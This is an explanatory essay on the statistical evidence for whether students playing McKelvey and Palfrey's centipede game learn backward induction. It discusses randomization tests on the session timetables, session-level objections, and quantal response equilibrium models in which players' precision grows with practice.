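# Do Students Learn Backward Induction by Playing the Centipede Game? The Statistical Evidence and Its Limits

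## What is the centipede game, and what would count as learning backward induction?

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives that player the larger share of a sum of money. Passing lets the sum grow and gives the other player the next turn. Game theorists use the game as a test case for backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move back to its first. Here the solution is to take at once. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reports laboratory experiments in which students rarely did this. Whether students come closer to this solution with practice is a question about learning, but "learning" can mean several things here that are easily confused.

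### The four-node game and its solution

The shorter of McKelvey and Palfrey's two versions has four nodes, which are points where one player must choose to take or pass. Two pots of money start at ten cents and forty cents. Whoever takes gets the larger pot and leaves the smaller one to the other player. Every pass doubles both pots. The first mover decides at nodes 1 and 3, the second mover decides at nodes 2 and 4, and both know all the amounts before they start.

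| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| First mover takes at node 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second mover takes at node 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First mover takes at node 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second mover takes at node 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction starts at node 4, where the second mover can take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60, so he takes. At node 3, the first mover can take $1.60 or pass and get $0.80 when he takes at node 4, so she takes. At node 2, the second mover can take $0.80 or pass and get $0.40 when she takes at node 3, so he takes. At node 1, the first mover can take $0.40 or pass and get $0.20 when he takes at node 2, so she takes. The game ends there, and the players earn $0.50 in total out of a possible $8.00. The argument assumes that each player cares only about their own money and expects the other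 to choose well at every later node.

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player would do at each of their nodes, including nodes that play may never reach. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are also best replies to each other from every node onward, whether or not play gets there. In the centipede game, backward induction finds the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player takes at all of their nodes.

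Even without the stricter condition, every Nash equilibrium ends the game at node 1. Suppose some equilibrium carried play past node 1, and consider the last node that play could reach. The player there must always take, either because play goes no further or, at node 4, because taking pays more. The player one node earlier passes at least some of the time, and passing earns that player half of what taking would. Passing is therefore not a best reply, so the strategies are not an equilibrium. Yet both players would be better off than at node 1 if the game ended at node 3, at node 4 or after a final pass. Ending at node 2 would leave the first mover worse off than taking at once.

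Nash equilibria can still differ in what the players would do at nodes they never reach. The second mover only has to be likely enough to take at node 2 that the first mover prefers to take $0.40 at node 1. Suppose he takes at node 2 with probability *q*, and she plans to take at node 3 if she gets the chance. Passing is then worth 0.20*q* + 1.60(1 − *q*) to her, which exceeds 0.40 only if *q* is below 6/7. The payoffs keep the same proportions as they double, so the same threshold applies at nodes 2 and 3. At any of the first three nodes, a player who wants only money therefore does better to pass if the chance that the opponent will pass next is above one in seven.

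The game was meant to raise this kind of doubt from the start. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced it as a passing example in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), a paper on whether a monopolist can scare off new competitors by cutting prices. Rosenthal advised players to assign probabilities to each other's later moves, as they would with any other risk, and work backward from those. The original game had ten nodes, according to Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (2016), and the name came in 1987 from Ken Binmore, whose version had a hundred. The backward solution looks even stranger in long versions. In an example from the Experimental Economics Center's *Using Backward Induction to solve a game in extensive form* (2006), the players could each get 100 by passing to the end, but the backward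 solution leaves them with 1 each. Theorists also dispute whether rational players must reason this way. In *A Note on the Centipede Game* (1996), Aumann shows that the first player takes immediately if there is common knowledge that players choose rationally, while Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, denies that rational players need to keep to the plan once someone has departed from it.

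### Four meanings of learning

Westveld and Hoff (2018), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed the four-node games that students played in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. They use a standard definition of learning as movement towards equilibrium through repeated play. This definition doesn't specify what has changed in the player, and at least four different changes could produce the movement seen in the data.

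In one sense, learning means that players make fewer errors. A student may press the wrong key, lose track of the turn or misjudge what a choice is worth. Westveld and Hoff model this kind of learning as a rise in precision, which is how closely choices follow expected payoffs. Errors also affect play well beyond the node where they occur, because sensible opponents allow for them. Rosenthal showed this by calculating play in his own game, assuming that players pick the better option more often the more it is worth to them. The player at the last node then takes with probability 0.9, and the player one node earlier, allowing for that, takes with probability 0.78. Passing becomes steadily more likely at earlier nodes, and is certain before the calculation reaches the first node.

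If students are learning to avoid errors, play should change gradually, and the change should be clearest at node 4. There the second mover doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, and passing costs him $1.60, though a generous player might pass on purpose because it gives the first mover an extra $5.60. Mistaken passes at node 1 should last longest, since they cost only $0.20 against an opponent who takes at node 2. But greater accuracy leads a first mover to take earlier only if her opponents are becoming accurate too. Against a second mover who decides by coin flip, a first mover who never errs should pass, because passing at both her nodes earns her $1.90 on average, while taking immediately earns her $0.40.

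Players may instead learn how other people play. A student may be able to compare payoffs but have a poor idea of what strangers will do, and ten games provide some evidence about that. As Iriberri and colleagues observe, passing early on is the best reply to the way people typically behave, so a student who passes at node 1 may have nothing to correct. The predicted change therefore depends on the opponents a student meets. Students should start taking at node 1 if their opponents keep taking at node 2, and go on passing if their opponents keep passing. Given the one-in-seven threshold, a first mover who simply counted outcomes would have to see second movers take at node 2 in at least nine of ten games before taking at node 1 became the better choice.

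This kind of learning should depend on each player's own history. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You*, a 1994 article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes something like this in the early experiments, where players who had been "burned" in earlier games took sooner in later ones. The learning should also weaken or reverse if the same player moves to a group that behaves differently. It can stall because a first mover who takes at node 1 never finds out what the second mover would have done, so a mistaken fear of being beaten to the money can persist through any number of games.

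A third possibility is that players come to reason more steps ahead. In the level-k model, one of the explanations that Iriberri and colleagues tested, people reason a limited number of steps and best respond to opponents who reason one step fewer. In a simple version, a one-step player assumes the opponent flips a coin at every node, a two-step player assumes a one-step opponent, and so on. In the four-node game, this version predicts that the first mover passes at both her nodes if she reasons one step, takes at node 3 if she reasons two or three, and takes at node 1 only if she reasons four. The second mover waits until node 4 to take if he reasons one or two steps, and takes at node 2 if he reasons three.

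A player who learns to look further ahead, one step at a time, should move from taking at one of her own nodes to taking at an earlier one, though a single added step may not change where she takes. Learning to take at node 1 should be harder in longer games, because it requires more steps. A player who learns this way can end up taking immediately without noticing that the same reasoning would solve a game of any length.

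"Learning backward induction" most naturally means grasping the argument itself, that the way to solve the game is to start at the end. This insight would probably come fairly suddenly. A student who had it could say what to do at every node, including those that play never reached, and could apply it immediately to a six-node game or to a quite different game with a last move. McKelvey and Palfrey's students would have had to work it out themselves. As Westveld and Hoff note, they heard the instructions, played a practice session and took a quiz, but nobody taught them what a good strategy would be.

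Students who have learned backward induction might still not play by it. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) reports two experiments in which expert players of sequential-move games adjusted to how well their opponents could reason backward. The experts took advantage of inexperienced opponents, whether the experimenter had told them an opponent was inexperienced or they had to infer it from the opponent's earlier performance. An expert who passes in the centipede game may therefore understand the backward solution completely and doubt only that the opponent does.

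### Why the stopping point is weak evidence

Suppose a first mover takes at node 3 in her second game and at node 1 in her ninth. She may be making fewer mistakes, responding to a run of second movers who took at node 2, thinking a step or two further ahead than before, or following the whole backward induction argument. In each case, the ninth game ends with the same payoffs, forty cents and ten cents. A first mover who keeps passing is also hard to interpret, because she could be confused, or she could understand the game very well and expect her opponents to pass.

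Ordinary play also reveals only part of the players' plans. When a second mover takes at node 2, the experimenter learns when he meant to stop, but learns only that the first mover meant to pass at node 1. She might have taken at node 3 or passed to the end. Iriberri and colleagues point out that live play reveals complete plans only for the people who stop early, which could lead a researcher to overestimate how many players follow the equilibrium. More information is lost as play moves towards the equilibrium, because fewer games reach the later nodes, including node 4, where errors would be easiest to recognise.

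One remedy is the reduced normal form, in which both players choose in advance, at the same time, the node at which they will take. The experimenter then observes a stopping point for every player in every game. But the stopping point doesn't show why the player chose it, and under the usual payoffs different theories often predict the same node. In the four-node game, a first mover who reasons two steps takes at node 3, and so does one who has learned from experience that second movers tend to pass at node 2 and take at node 4. Iriberri and colleagues found that the two common payoff schemes separate the leading explanations poorly. To tell the four kinds of learning apart, an experimenter needs evidence beyond the stopping point, such as a measure of what players expect of each other, their play in a new game, or their play after a change of opponents partway through.

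### Why opponents change after every game

If the same two students played each other ten times, their ten games would in effect be one long game. A student might pass in the first game to build goodwill, or take in the fifth to retaliate for the fourth. Under strict backward induction, they would still take immediately in every game, because they would do so in the last game whatever had happened before, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier game. But if play stopped earlier and earlier, an experimenter could not tell whether the students had learned something about the game or had lost goodwill toward each other.

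McKelvey and Palfrey rotated the second movers after every game. In a session with ten players on each side, each first mover met each second mover exactly once, over computers that concealed who was playing whom. According to Engineering & Science, this was meant to stop players from exploiting what they had learned about a particular opponent. Under the timetable that Westveld and Hoff reproduce, the effects of a player's choices also cannot travel through other people and return to that player within the ten games, so a first mover who passes in game 1 cannot be repaid for it, even indirectly. Other experimenters use a looser arrangement. In *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) re-paired their players anonymously and at random after each of twenty rounds, so the same two people could meet again without knowing it.

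Rotating partners removes the history between any two players, but students can still learn how the group generally plays. After playing nine strangers, a first mover may have a fair idea of how often second movers take at node 2, and may start taking at node 1 for that reason alone, without having thought about node 4.

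## Did students take earlier as they gained experience?

McKelvey and Palfrey recruited undergraduates from Pasadena City College and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Engineering & Science reports that 138 students took part in seven sessions, each attending only one. At the start of a session, each student was randomly assigned to move first or second and kept that role throughout. Students played nine or ten games, each against a new opponent, and received their winnings in cash.

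Three sessions used the four-node game described above. Three others used a six-node version, in which the pots double for two more turns, so a first mover whose opponent passes on the last turn gets $25.60. In the remaining session, students played the four-node game with every amount multiplied by four, so the largest prize was also $25.60. One student went home with $75 after less than an hour. According to Engineering & Science, taking forty cents at the start of each of ten games would have earned a student $7, including the $3 fee for showing up.

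Very few games ended at the first node, where backward induction predicts they all would. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first mover took immediately in 7% of four-node games, 1% of six-node games and 15% of high-stakes games. The last figure is weak evidence that higher stakes doubled the rate, because it comes from one group of students, and two first movers who took immediately nearly every time could account for the whole 15%. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) left the high-stakes version out of their analysis in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* because it has so few observations. Across all seven sessions, according to Engineering & Science, only one student took at every opportunity, while nine passed even on the fourth turn.

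### The first game and the last

Those percentages pool whole sessions, so they can't show whether students changed how they played. *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010) gives the proportions of four-node games that ended at each point in the first and last rounds. Together, the three sessions had 29 students in each role, so each round had 29 games, and the proportions convert into whole numbers of games. The take rate in the table is the share of players reaching a node who took there.

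| Where the game ended | First round: share of games | First round: take rate | Last round: share of games | Last round: take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0% | 0 of 29 (0%) | 10% | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Node 2 | 28% | 8 of 29 (28%) | 48% | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Node 3 | 38% | 11 of 21 (52%) | 35% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Node 4 | 24% | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3% | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Nobody took | 10% | | 3% | |

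The most common ending moved from node 3 in the first round to node 2 in the last. Second movers became about twice as likely to take at node 2, and first movers who reached node 3 took there much more often. Only two games in the last round reached node 4, too few to tell much about whether behavior there changed. If a game in which nobody takes counts as ending at step 5, the average ending fell from 3.2 to 2.4. The average pair's combined earnings fell from $2.83 to $1.64.

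The further a game had gone, the more likely students were to take, except in the two games that reached node 4 in the last round. McKelvey and Palfrey explained this pattern by supposing that players suspect a few opponents are altruists, who pass at every node, so passing early is worthwhile.

The six-node games began in a similar way. In the first round, none ended at node 1, 10% ended at node 2, 10% at node 3, 31% at node 4, 35% at node 5 and 10% at node 6, and in 3% nobody took. Only about one in nine players who reached node 2 or node 3 took there. The rate was 39% at node 4 and above 70% at the last two nodes. Ho and Su say that endings shifted in this version too, but they give no figures for its last round. A later paper, *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1991), also mentions regular changes in behaviour over time.

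### Could the decline be chance?

Comparing the first round with the last uses only 58 of the four-node games. Westveld and Hoff used all 281, with 100 from each of the two sessions that had ten players a side and 81 from the session that had nine. They scored each game from 1 to 5 by where it ended and fitted a straight line to the scores against the game number. The slope was −0.067, so each game ended on average about a fifteenth of a node earlier than the one before, and the tenth ended 0.6 of a node earlier than the first. The average would change by the same amount if six games in ten ended one node earlier and the other four ended in the same place.

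A smoothed curve through the same data was also roughly straight, so the change seems to have continued through the session. El-Gamal and his co-authors had instead expected most of the learning to be over by later rounds, so they had each student play only two games in their follow-up experiment.

It is harder to judge how much of a slope this size could be due to chance. The usual formula for a regression slope's margin of error treats the 281 games as independent, but the same 58 students played them all, nine or ten games each. If one second mover always waits until node 4, all of that student's games tend to run long for the same reason. Westveld and Hoff tested for such habits and found that students in both roles differed from one another by far more than chance would explain.

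The ordinary formula can overstate or understate the uncertainty in the slope. In this experiment, stable habits make it overstate the uncertainty. Every student plays once in each round, so a habit of passing raises the early and late averages equally and doesn't affect the slope, but it still adds to the scatter that the formula treats as noise. If students influence each other, the formula can understate the uncertainty. Suppose a few second movers take early in round 3, and their opponents become wary and take early against other people. Dozens of later games then move together, but the formula treats each one as independent evidence of a decline.

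Westveld and Hoff got around the formula with a randomization test, which compares the observed slope with the slopes that appear when the rounds are reshuffled. The test relies on the timetable of the sessions, which statisticians call a Latin square. If the first movers are the rows of a table, the second movers are the columns, and each cell holds the number of the game in which that pair met, then every game number appears exactly once in each row and once in each column. Here is an invented session with three players on each side:

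| | Second mover X | Second mover Y | Second mover Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover A | Game 1, ended at node 4 | Game 2, ended at node 3 | Game 3, ended at node 2 |
| First mover B | Game 3, ended at node 2 | Game 1, ended at node 3 | Game 2, ended at node 3 |
| First mover C | Game 2, ended at node 2 | Game 3, ended at node 2 | Game 1, ended at node 3 |

The average ending falls from 3.3 in game 1 to 2.7 in game 2 and 2.0 in game 3, a slope of −0.67. If the game number makes no difference, each pair would have ended their game at the same node whenever they met, so players A and B could have swapped timetables without changing any endings. A would have met X in game 3, Y in game 1 and Z in game 2, while B would have met X, Y and Z in games 1, 2 and 3. After the swap, the averages are 2.7, 2.3 and 3.0, and the slope is slightly positive. Swapping rows or columns always gives another valid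 timetable, in which everyone still meets everyone once and nobody plays two games at the same time. Shuffling the 281 endings freely would give many timetables that the experimenters could not have used.

With three players a side, only twelve timetables are possible, so even the steepest decline would come up one time in twelve by chance. But swapping rows and columns produces more than a trillion timetables with ten a side. Westveld and Hoff drew 1,000 of these reshuffles, made within each session, and calculated the slope across all three sessions for each. The method doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, which is useful because a game can end in only five ways.

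None of the 1,000 reshuffled slopes was as steep as the real one. Westveld and Hoff report a p-value of 0, which is the probability of a decline this steep if the game number made no difference. It can't be exactly zero, because the students' actual timetable is one of the possible shuffles. Counting it gives 1 in 1,001, so the result is better reported as p below about 0.001. Showing that p is smaller would take more reshuffles. Even so, luck in the order of the games is a very poor explanation for the decline in these three sessions.

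### Do the separate sessions show it?

Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, questioned whether McKelvey and Palfrey's students were converging on the equilibrium. They plotted the average ending in each round for each six-node session. They saw no clear convergence, and found no significant movement towards earlier endings in any session. They suggested that McKelvey and Palfrey saw convergence because they had pooled their data. Nagel and Tang's own students had played a longer version a hundred times with no clear movement towards the equilibrium.

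Westveld and Hoff's test doesn't answer this objection directly, because it uses the four-node sessions. Students might well learn more readily in the shorter game, in which case both papers would be right about the games they studied. But pooling is a concern in any analysis that combines sessions, so it could have affected the four-node result too.

Pooling the sessions could create a decline if the mix of sessions changed along the way. It did change, because the session with nine players a side stopped after nine games and is missing from the average for game 10. If its games tended to run long, its absence would make play in game 10 appear to end earlier than it should. But even if its games had run a whole node longer than the others, this would add only about −0.013 to the slope. Westveld and Hoff's reshuffling also keeps every game in its own session, so the same distortion affects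 the reshuffled slopes and can't explain why the real one is steeper.

A more serious possibility is that one session supplied most of the decline. The pooled slope is close to a weighted average of the three sessions' own slopes, so three flat sessions could not have produced it, but one steep session and two flat ones could. Westveld and Hoff don't give the slopes separately. The 29 games in the last round ended a total of 22 nodes earlier than the 29 in the first. If one ten-pair session accounted for all of this and the other two didn't change, its average would have had to drop by 2.2 nodes. Passing would have nearly collapsed in that session, which seems unlikely, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

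Looking at sessions one at a time is also unreliable, because each point on the plot averages only nine or ten games. In the first round of the six-node version, individual endings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 nodes. With that much variation, the average of ten games would typically miss its underlying value by about 0.4 of a node, which is most of the 0.6 that the four-node students moved in an entire session.

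If the six-node students were taking earlier at the same pace as the four-node students, a single session would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant decline, and nearly a third of the time none of the three sessions would show one. This rough calculation treats their games as independent. Nagel and Tang's plots are therefore weak evidence that six-node students did not take earlier as they gained experience. The evidence that they did isn't strong either, since Ho and Su report no test for their remark about the six-node game.

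I think Nagel and Tang's objection is strongest as a point about the number of groups. Students in a session play each other, so a few people can cause a whole room to drift towards early taking. If each room were equally likely to drift either way, three rooms would all drift towards earlier taking one time in eight. Reshuffling the games within a session shows that endings in these three rooms depended on when the games took place, but it can't show that a fourth room would have gone the same way.

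*On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports a replication in which play unravelled towards the subgame-perfect equilibrium somewhat faster than in the original. As in the original, students played ten rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent. Because the replication used new students, it is better evidence than any further analysis of the 1992 data that the trend was not peculiar to the three original groups.

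### How close did they come to the equilibrium?

Economists still describe the 1992 results in contradictory ways. Ho and Su treat unravelling as an established fact about the game, and define it as play moving closer to backward induction with repetition until the two match. Georgalos (2019), in *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games*, cites the same experiment for the view that there is very little evidence of learning or convergence in repeated play.

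Much of this disagreement comes from confusing earlier taking with taking at node 1. Students in the four-node game did take earlier with experience, but 26 of the 29 first movers still passed at node 1 in their last game. Games were ending at node 2.4 on average, and it would take about 21 more games for that average to fall to node 1 at 0.067 of a node per game. Nine or ten rounds can't show whether the pace would hold for that long. Play could just as well have settled around node 2, and a straight line fitted to the first ten games would look much the same.

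The trend also doesn't show what caused it. Students in later games had more experience, but they had also been sitting at a computer for longer. By the ninth or tenth game they may have been bored, and taking early is the quickest way to finish a game. They also knew from the start how many games they would play, and some may have become less willing to gamble on a stranger as the end approached. The test rejects the hypothesis that the round made no difference, but either of these explanations could produce that result, as could experience. To separate them from experience, an experimenter would need something like a group of newcomers who join late in the session, or students who spend the same hour on another task before their first game.

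If experience was the cause, it is still unclear what the students had learned, because moving towards equilibrium didn't always mean making more money. At the take rates in the table, a first mover who passed at node 1 and planned to take at node 3 could expect about $1.21 in the first round and $0.85 in the last, which was still more than twice the $0.40 from taking at once. The second movers' incentive to pass fell much more. At node 2, where taking was worth $0.80, passing and planning to take at node 4 was worth about $1.73 in the first round but only $0.87 in the last. That last figure is based on just twelve games that reached node 3, so it could easily have been below $0.80.

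## Can the change be explained as a fall in players' errors?

A student who makes fewer mistakes will play differently, and so will opponents who expect fewer mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) models both effects together. In this model, players choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always, and they allow for everyone's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, developed a version for games with turns and applied it to their centipede data. Westveld and Hoff then let the errors shrink from one game to the next. Their model reproduces the drift towards earlier endings well, but under their estimates a student who takes at node 1 or node 2 is usually making a mistake.

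### Working back from node 4

The model supposes that a player sees the expected payoff of each option with some random deviation added, and picks whichever looks larger. The deviations might come from miscalculation or inattention. As Westveld and Hoff point out, players may also want something other than what the experimenters assume they want, and the model counts that as error too. With the usual assumption about how the deviations are distributed, the chance that a player takes is

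take rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(T − P)))

The odds of taking are e^(λ(T − P)) to 1, where T is the payoff from taking and P is the average payoff from passing, both in dollars, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0, a player is equally likely to take or pass. At λ = 1, the odds that a player chooses the better option are about 2.7 to 1 when it is worth a dollar more. As λ grows without limit, the errors disappear.

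The calculation starts at node 4, where the second mover gets $3.20 for taking and $1.60 for passing. With λ = 1, he takes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or 0.83, and passes by mistake the other 17% of the time.

At node 3, that mistake matters a great deal to the first mover because it would give her $6.40. Passing is worth 0.83 × $0.80 + 0.17 × $6.40, or about $1.74, slightly more than the $1.60 she gets from taking, so she takes a little less than half the time. The second mover at node 2 makes the same kind of calculation, allowing for her behaviour at node 3 and his own possible mistake at node 4. The first mover at node 1 allows for everything that follows, including her own errors at node 3.

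| Node | Who moves | Taking pays | Passing is worth | Take rate at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Second mover | $3.20 | $1.60 | 0.83 |
| 3 | First mover | $1.60 | $1.74 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Second mover | $0.80 | $1.75 | 0.28 |
| 1 | First mover | $0.40 | $1.27 | 0.30 |

This explanation still assumes backward induction, but by players who sometimes make errors. A 17% error rate at the last node is enough to make passing the better choice at all three earlier nodes.

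### Higher precision can delay taking

In this game, making fewer errors always brings players closer to the equilibrium at node 4, but not at the other nodes. Players who choose at random take at node 1 half the time. As λ rises and errors fall, that rate drops to 30% at λ = 1 and to a low of about 23.5% when λ is a little above 2. It then climbs, returning to 50% only when λ is around 5 and reaching 85% at λ = 10.

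The dip occurs because a more accurate first mover passes more as long as her opponents still err often. Passing loses its value only when errors later in the game have become rare. In their introduction to QRE, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) find the same fall and rise using a different formula for the errors.

A group that began at λ = 0 and slowly became more accurate would therefore first move away from the equilibrium. Its games would end at node 1.9 on average at first, and at node 2.5 once λ reached 1. The students didn't start anywhere near λ = 0. In the first round, none of the 29 first movers took at node 1, while about half would have if they had been choosing at random.

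The 23.5% floor is also a serious problem for the model in its simplest form. In McKelvey and Palfrey's *Erratum* (2015), which corrects two tables in their 1998 paper, the best-fitting single value of the precision λ for the four-node game is 1.70. At that value, the model predicts that 25% of first movers take at node 1 and 94% of second movers take at node 4. The observed rates were 7% and 75%. No other value of λ could bring the first prediction much lower. If all players have the same precision, errors alone can't explain how often first movers passed at node 1.

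### Letting precision grow with practice

Westveld and Hoff changed the model to give first and second movers separate precisions and to let both precisions grow with the number of games played. In game *t*, the precision is λe^(β*t*), where λ is a base level for the role and β is a growth rate common to both roles. A positive β means that precision rises with practice.

They estimated the three numbers by Bayesian methods, which start with a very wide range of possible values and return a distribution showing which ones are plausible given the data. The distributions' averages were 3.275 for the first movers' base precision, 1.082 for the second movers' and 0.034 for β. All of the roughly 20,000 values of β they drew from its distribution were above zero.

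A growth rate of 0.034 means that precision rises by 3.5% per game, or about 36% between game 1 and game 10. The calculation above converts the estimates into take rates, which can be compared with the first-round and last-round figures from Ho and Su.

| Node | Model, game 1 | Students, first round | Model, game 10 | Students, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | 48% | 54% |
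| 3 | 50% | 52% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 86% | 70% | 92% | 50% (2 games) |

For a model with three adjustable numbers, this is a very good match at the first three nodes. It also gets the overall trend right. The average ending in the model falls from 3.0 to 2.5, or about 0.06 of a node per game, against the 0.067 that Westveld and Hoff measured. They confirmed this with a posterior predictive check, in which they simulated 20,000 sets of results from the fitted model and calculated the slope in each. The simulated decline was at least as steep as the real one 42% of the time, so the real slope is a quite ordinary result for the model. (The same kind of check showed that the model badly understates how much individual students differed.)

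Most of the movement is at nodes 2 and 3. At node 1, a 36% gain in precision adds only about three percentage points.

Even that small rise comes from first movers making an error more often, not from correcting one. With these estimates, passing at node 1 is worth $1.22 in game 1 and $0.90 in game 10, while taking pays $0.40. Taking is therefore an error in both games, but first movers do it slightly more often by game 10 because its cost falls from $0.82 to about $0.50. The cost of taking also falls at node 2, from $0.89 in expected winnings in game 1 to only $0.05 in game 10. Second movers are then nearly indifferent between taking and passing, and the model predicts that they take almost exactly half the time.

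The rise in the model's take rate at node 1 from 6% to 9% is the net result of two opposite effects. If only the first movers had become more precise, the rate would have fallen to 2%, because they would have become better at seeing that passing had the higher expected payoff. If only the second movers had become more precise, it would have risen to about 13%. Westveld and Hoff show that, in general, greater precision among first movers can push their take rate at node 1 towards either one or zero, depending on how precise the second movers are. Error-free first movers would switch from passing to taking once the second movers' precision passed about 4.5. Below that, second movers take at node 2 less than six times in seven, so passing still has the higher expected payoff. The second movers' estimated precision in game 10 is 1.5.

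So the model's explanation of the trend starts at node 4. In the model, second movers pass there by mistake 14% of the time in game 1 and 8% in game 10. First movers who pass at node 3 are then less likely to receive $6.40, and play at the earlier nodes adjusts in turn. But node 4 has the least data and the model's worst fit. Only 57 of the 281 games reached it. The model implies about 50 takes in those games, and there were 43. Only two games reached node 4 in the last round, too few to show whether passing there became rarer. The estimate of β comes mostly from the earlier nodes, and the fall in errors at node 4 is inferred from them.

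### How well do the rival models fit?

Westveld and Hoff compared their two learning models with two models fitted by McKelvey and Palfrey and with an ordered probit, a standard statistical model for ordered outcomes. The probit describes how endings shift with the game number and includes no game theory.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Log-likelihood | BIC as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE, one precision | 1 | −424.91 | −855.47 |
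| QRE, one precision, with altruists | 2 | −402.50 | −782.55 |
| QRE, one precision that grows | 2 | −417.81 | −846.90 |
| QRE, separate precisions that grow | 3 | −380.20 | −777.31 |
| Ordered probit | 5 | −376.93 | −782.05 |

The log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the endings that occurred, and a figure closer to zero is better. A model in which players flip a coin at every node scores about −527. Extra adjustable numbers always help a model fit, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes them. In this table, BIC is twice the log-likelihood minus 5.64 (the natural logarithm of 281) for each adjustable number. The highest, or least negative, BIC is best here, although many textbooks reverse the sign and look for the lowest.

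The altruist model's printed BIC of −782.55 doesn't match its other entries. A log-likelihood of −402.5 with two adjustable parameters gives a BIC of about −816. The erratum also lists −402.5 for this model, so the error is probably in the BIC. The best-fitting model is the same either way, but the altruist model drops from a near tie for second place to well behind the probit.

The probit has the highest raw likelihood of the five models. The winning QRE model beats it on BIC by 4.7 points, usually read as odds of about ten to one, because it has two fewer free parameters. This counts in the QRE model's favour, since it uses the game's payoffs to capture what the probit needs extra parameters to fit. But it is weak evidence about how the students were thinking. The probit only describes the trend and fits the endings at least as well, so a good fit alone can't show that the trend came from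 falling errors.

The table also shows that learning improves the fit much less than the difference between the roles does. Letting a single precision grow improves the log-likelihood by 7.1, and splitting it by role improves it by a further 37.6. The table has no model with separate precisions that stay constant, but fitting one to the pooled take rates in the erratum gives a log-likelihood of about −387, so growth again adds about 7. That is still a clear gain of about 8 points on BIC, although the calculation wrongly treats the 281 games as independent. The assumed shape of the errors also affects the fit nearly as much as learning does. The economist Klaus Zauner's version of the one-precision model, in which errors follow a bell curve and precision never changes, has a log-likelihood of −418.3 in the erratum.

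### What counts as an error?

First movers' estimated precision is three times that of second movers, which is odd because the experimenters assigned the roles at random. Goeree and colleagues, discussing a different game, argue that random assignment is a good reason to give both roles the same precision. Chance could have put slightly more careful students in one role, but it could hardly have produced a threefold difference across 58 people.

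Generosity at node 4 is a more likely explanation. Some second movers may have passed there on purpose, but the model counts every such pass as an error, which lowers the estimated precision of all second movers. The estimated precision of first movers is then very high, because they reliably pass at node 1 against opponents who, under the model, often make errors. The altruist model gives a similar result with a shared precision of 3.31 and 4% of players who always pass. It predicts that 8.5% of first movers take at node 1, which is far closer to the actual 7% than the plain QRE model's prediction.

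McKelvey and Palfrey concluded in 1998 that QRE could account for behaviour they had earlier put down to altruism. Their likelihoods don't support this for the four-node game, since adding altruists improves the fit by 22 with one extra parameter. Another version of the game provides better evidence for errors. In Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996), the two players divide a fixed total, so passing can't make the pair better off. Players still often passed, and a QRE model fitted best among those the paper tested. Evidently something other than generosity can keep players passing, but this doesn't show that it declined with practice in the 1992 experiment.

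QRE also assumes that players know from the first game how often others err. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, distinguish two requirements of standard theory: that players choose the best option given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about each other are correct. QRE relaxes only the first, and correct beliefs are a lot to assume of students playing strangers. If students began with poor guesses about each other and improved them, while their own choices stayed just as error-prone, the model could represent this only as a change in precision. Westveld and Hoff (2013), in *Modeling of the learning process in centipede games*, the published version of their analysis, loosen the assumption that players know their opponents' strategies from the start, but the students in their model still don't form beliefs from the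 games they have seen.

In 2008 the economists Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok raised a more basic objection, that QRE can fit any behaviour if the errors can take any form and can differ from one option to another. Goeree and colleagues reply that the usual assumption, that the errors on all options are independent and follow the same distribution, rules out many patterns of behaviour. They add that the test becomes much stricter when the same precision has to fit several versions of a game.

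That is a fair standard, and the logistic version of the model doesn't meet it. In the erratum, the estimated precision is 1.70 in the four-node game and 0.61 in the six-node game, and the ranges don't come close to overlapping. A student's precision shouldn't fall by almost two thirds because the game has two more turns.

The problem is clearer in the high-stakes session, where every payoff was multiplied by four. Because precision is measured per dollar, this has the same effect in the model as multiplying precision by four. With a precision of 1.70, the model then predicts that 67% of first movers take at node 1. With the growing-precision estimates, it predicts a rise from 50% in the first game to 83% in the tenth. EconPort puts the actual rate at 15%. That figure comes from a single session, but it would have to be very far off for the model's predictions to be right.

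One repair is to let choices depend on the ratio of the payoffs instead of the difference between them, so that a player takes $3.20 over $1.60 as often as $32 over $16. Goeree and colleagues fitted such a rule to the four-node and six-node games together, using the same precision for both. The rule correctly predicts that taking becomes more common at each later node, but its predicted rates are quite inaccurate. In the four-node game, it predicts that first movers take 16% of the time at node 1 and 37% at node 3, while the real rates were 7% and 64%.

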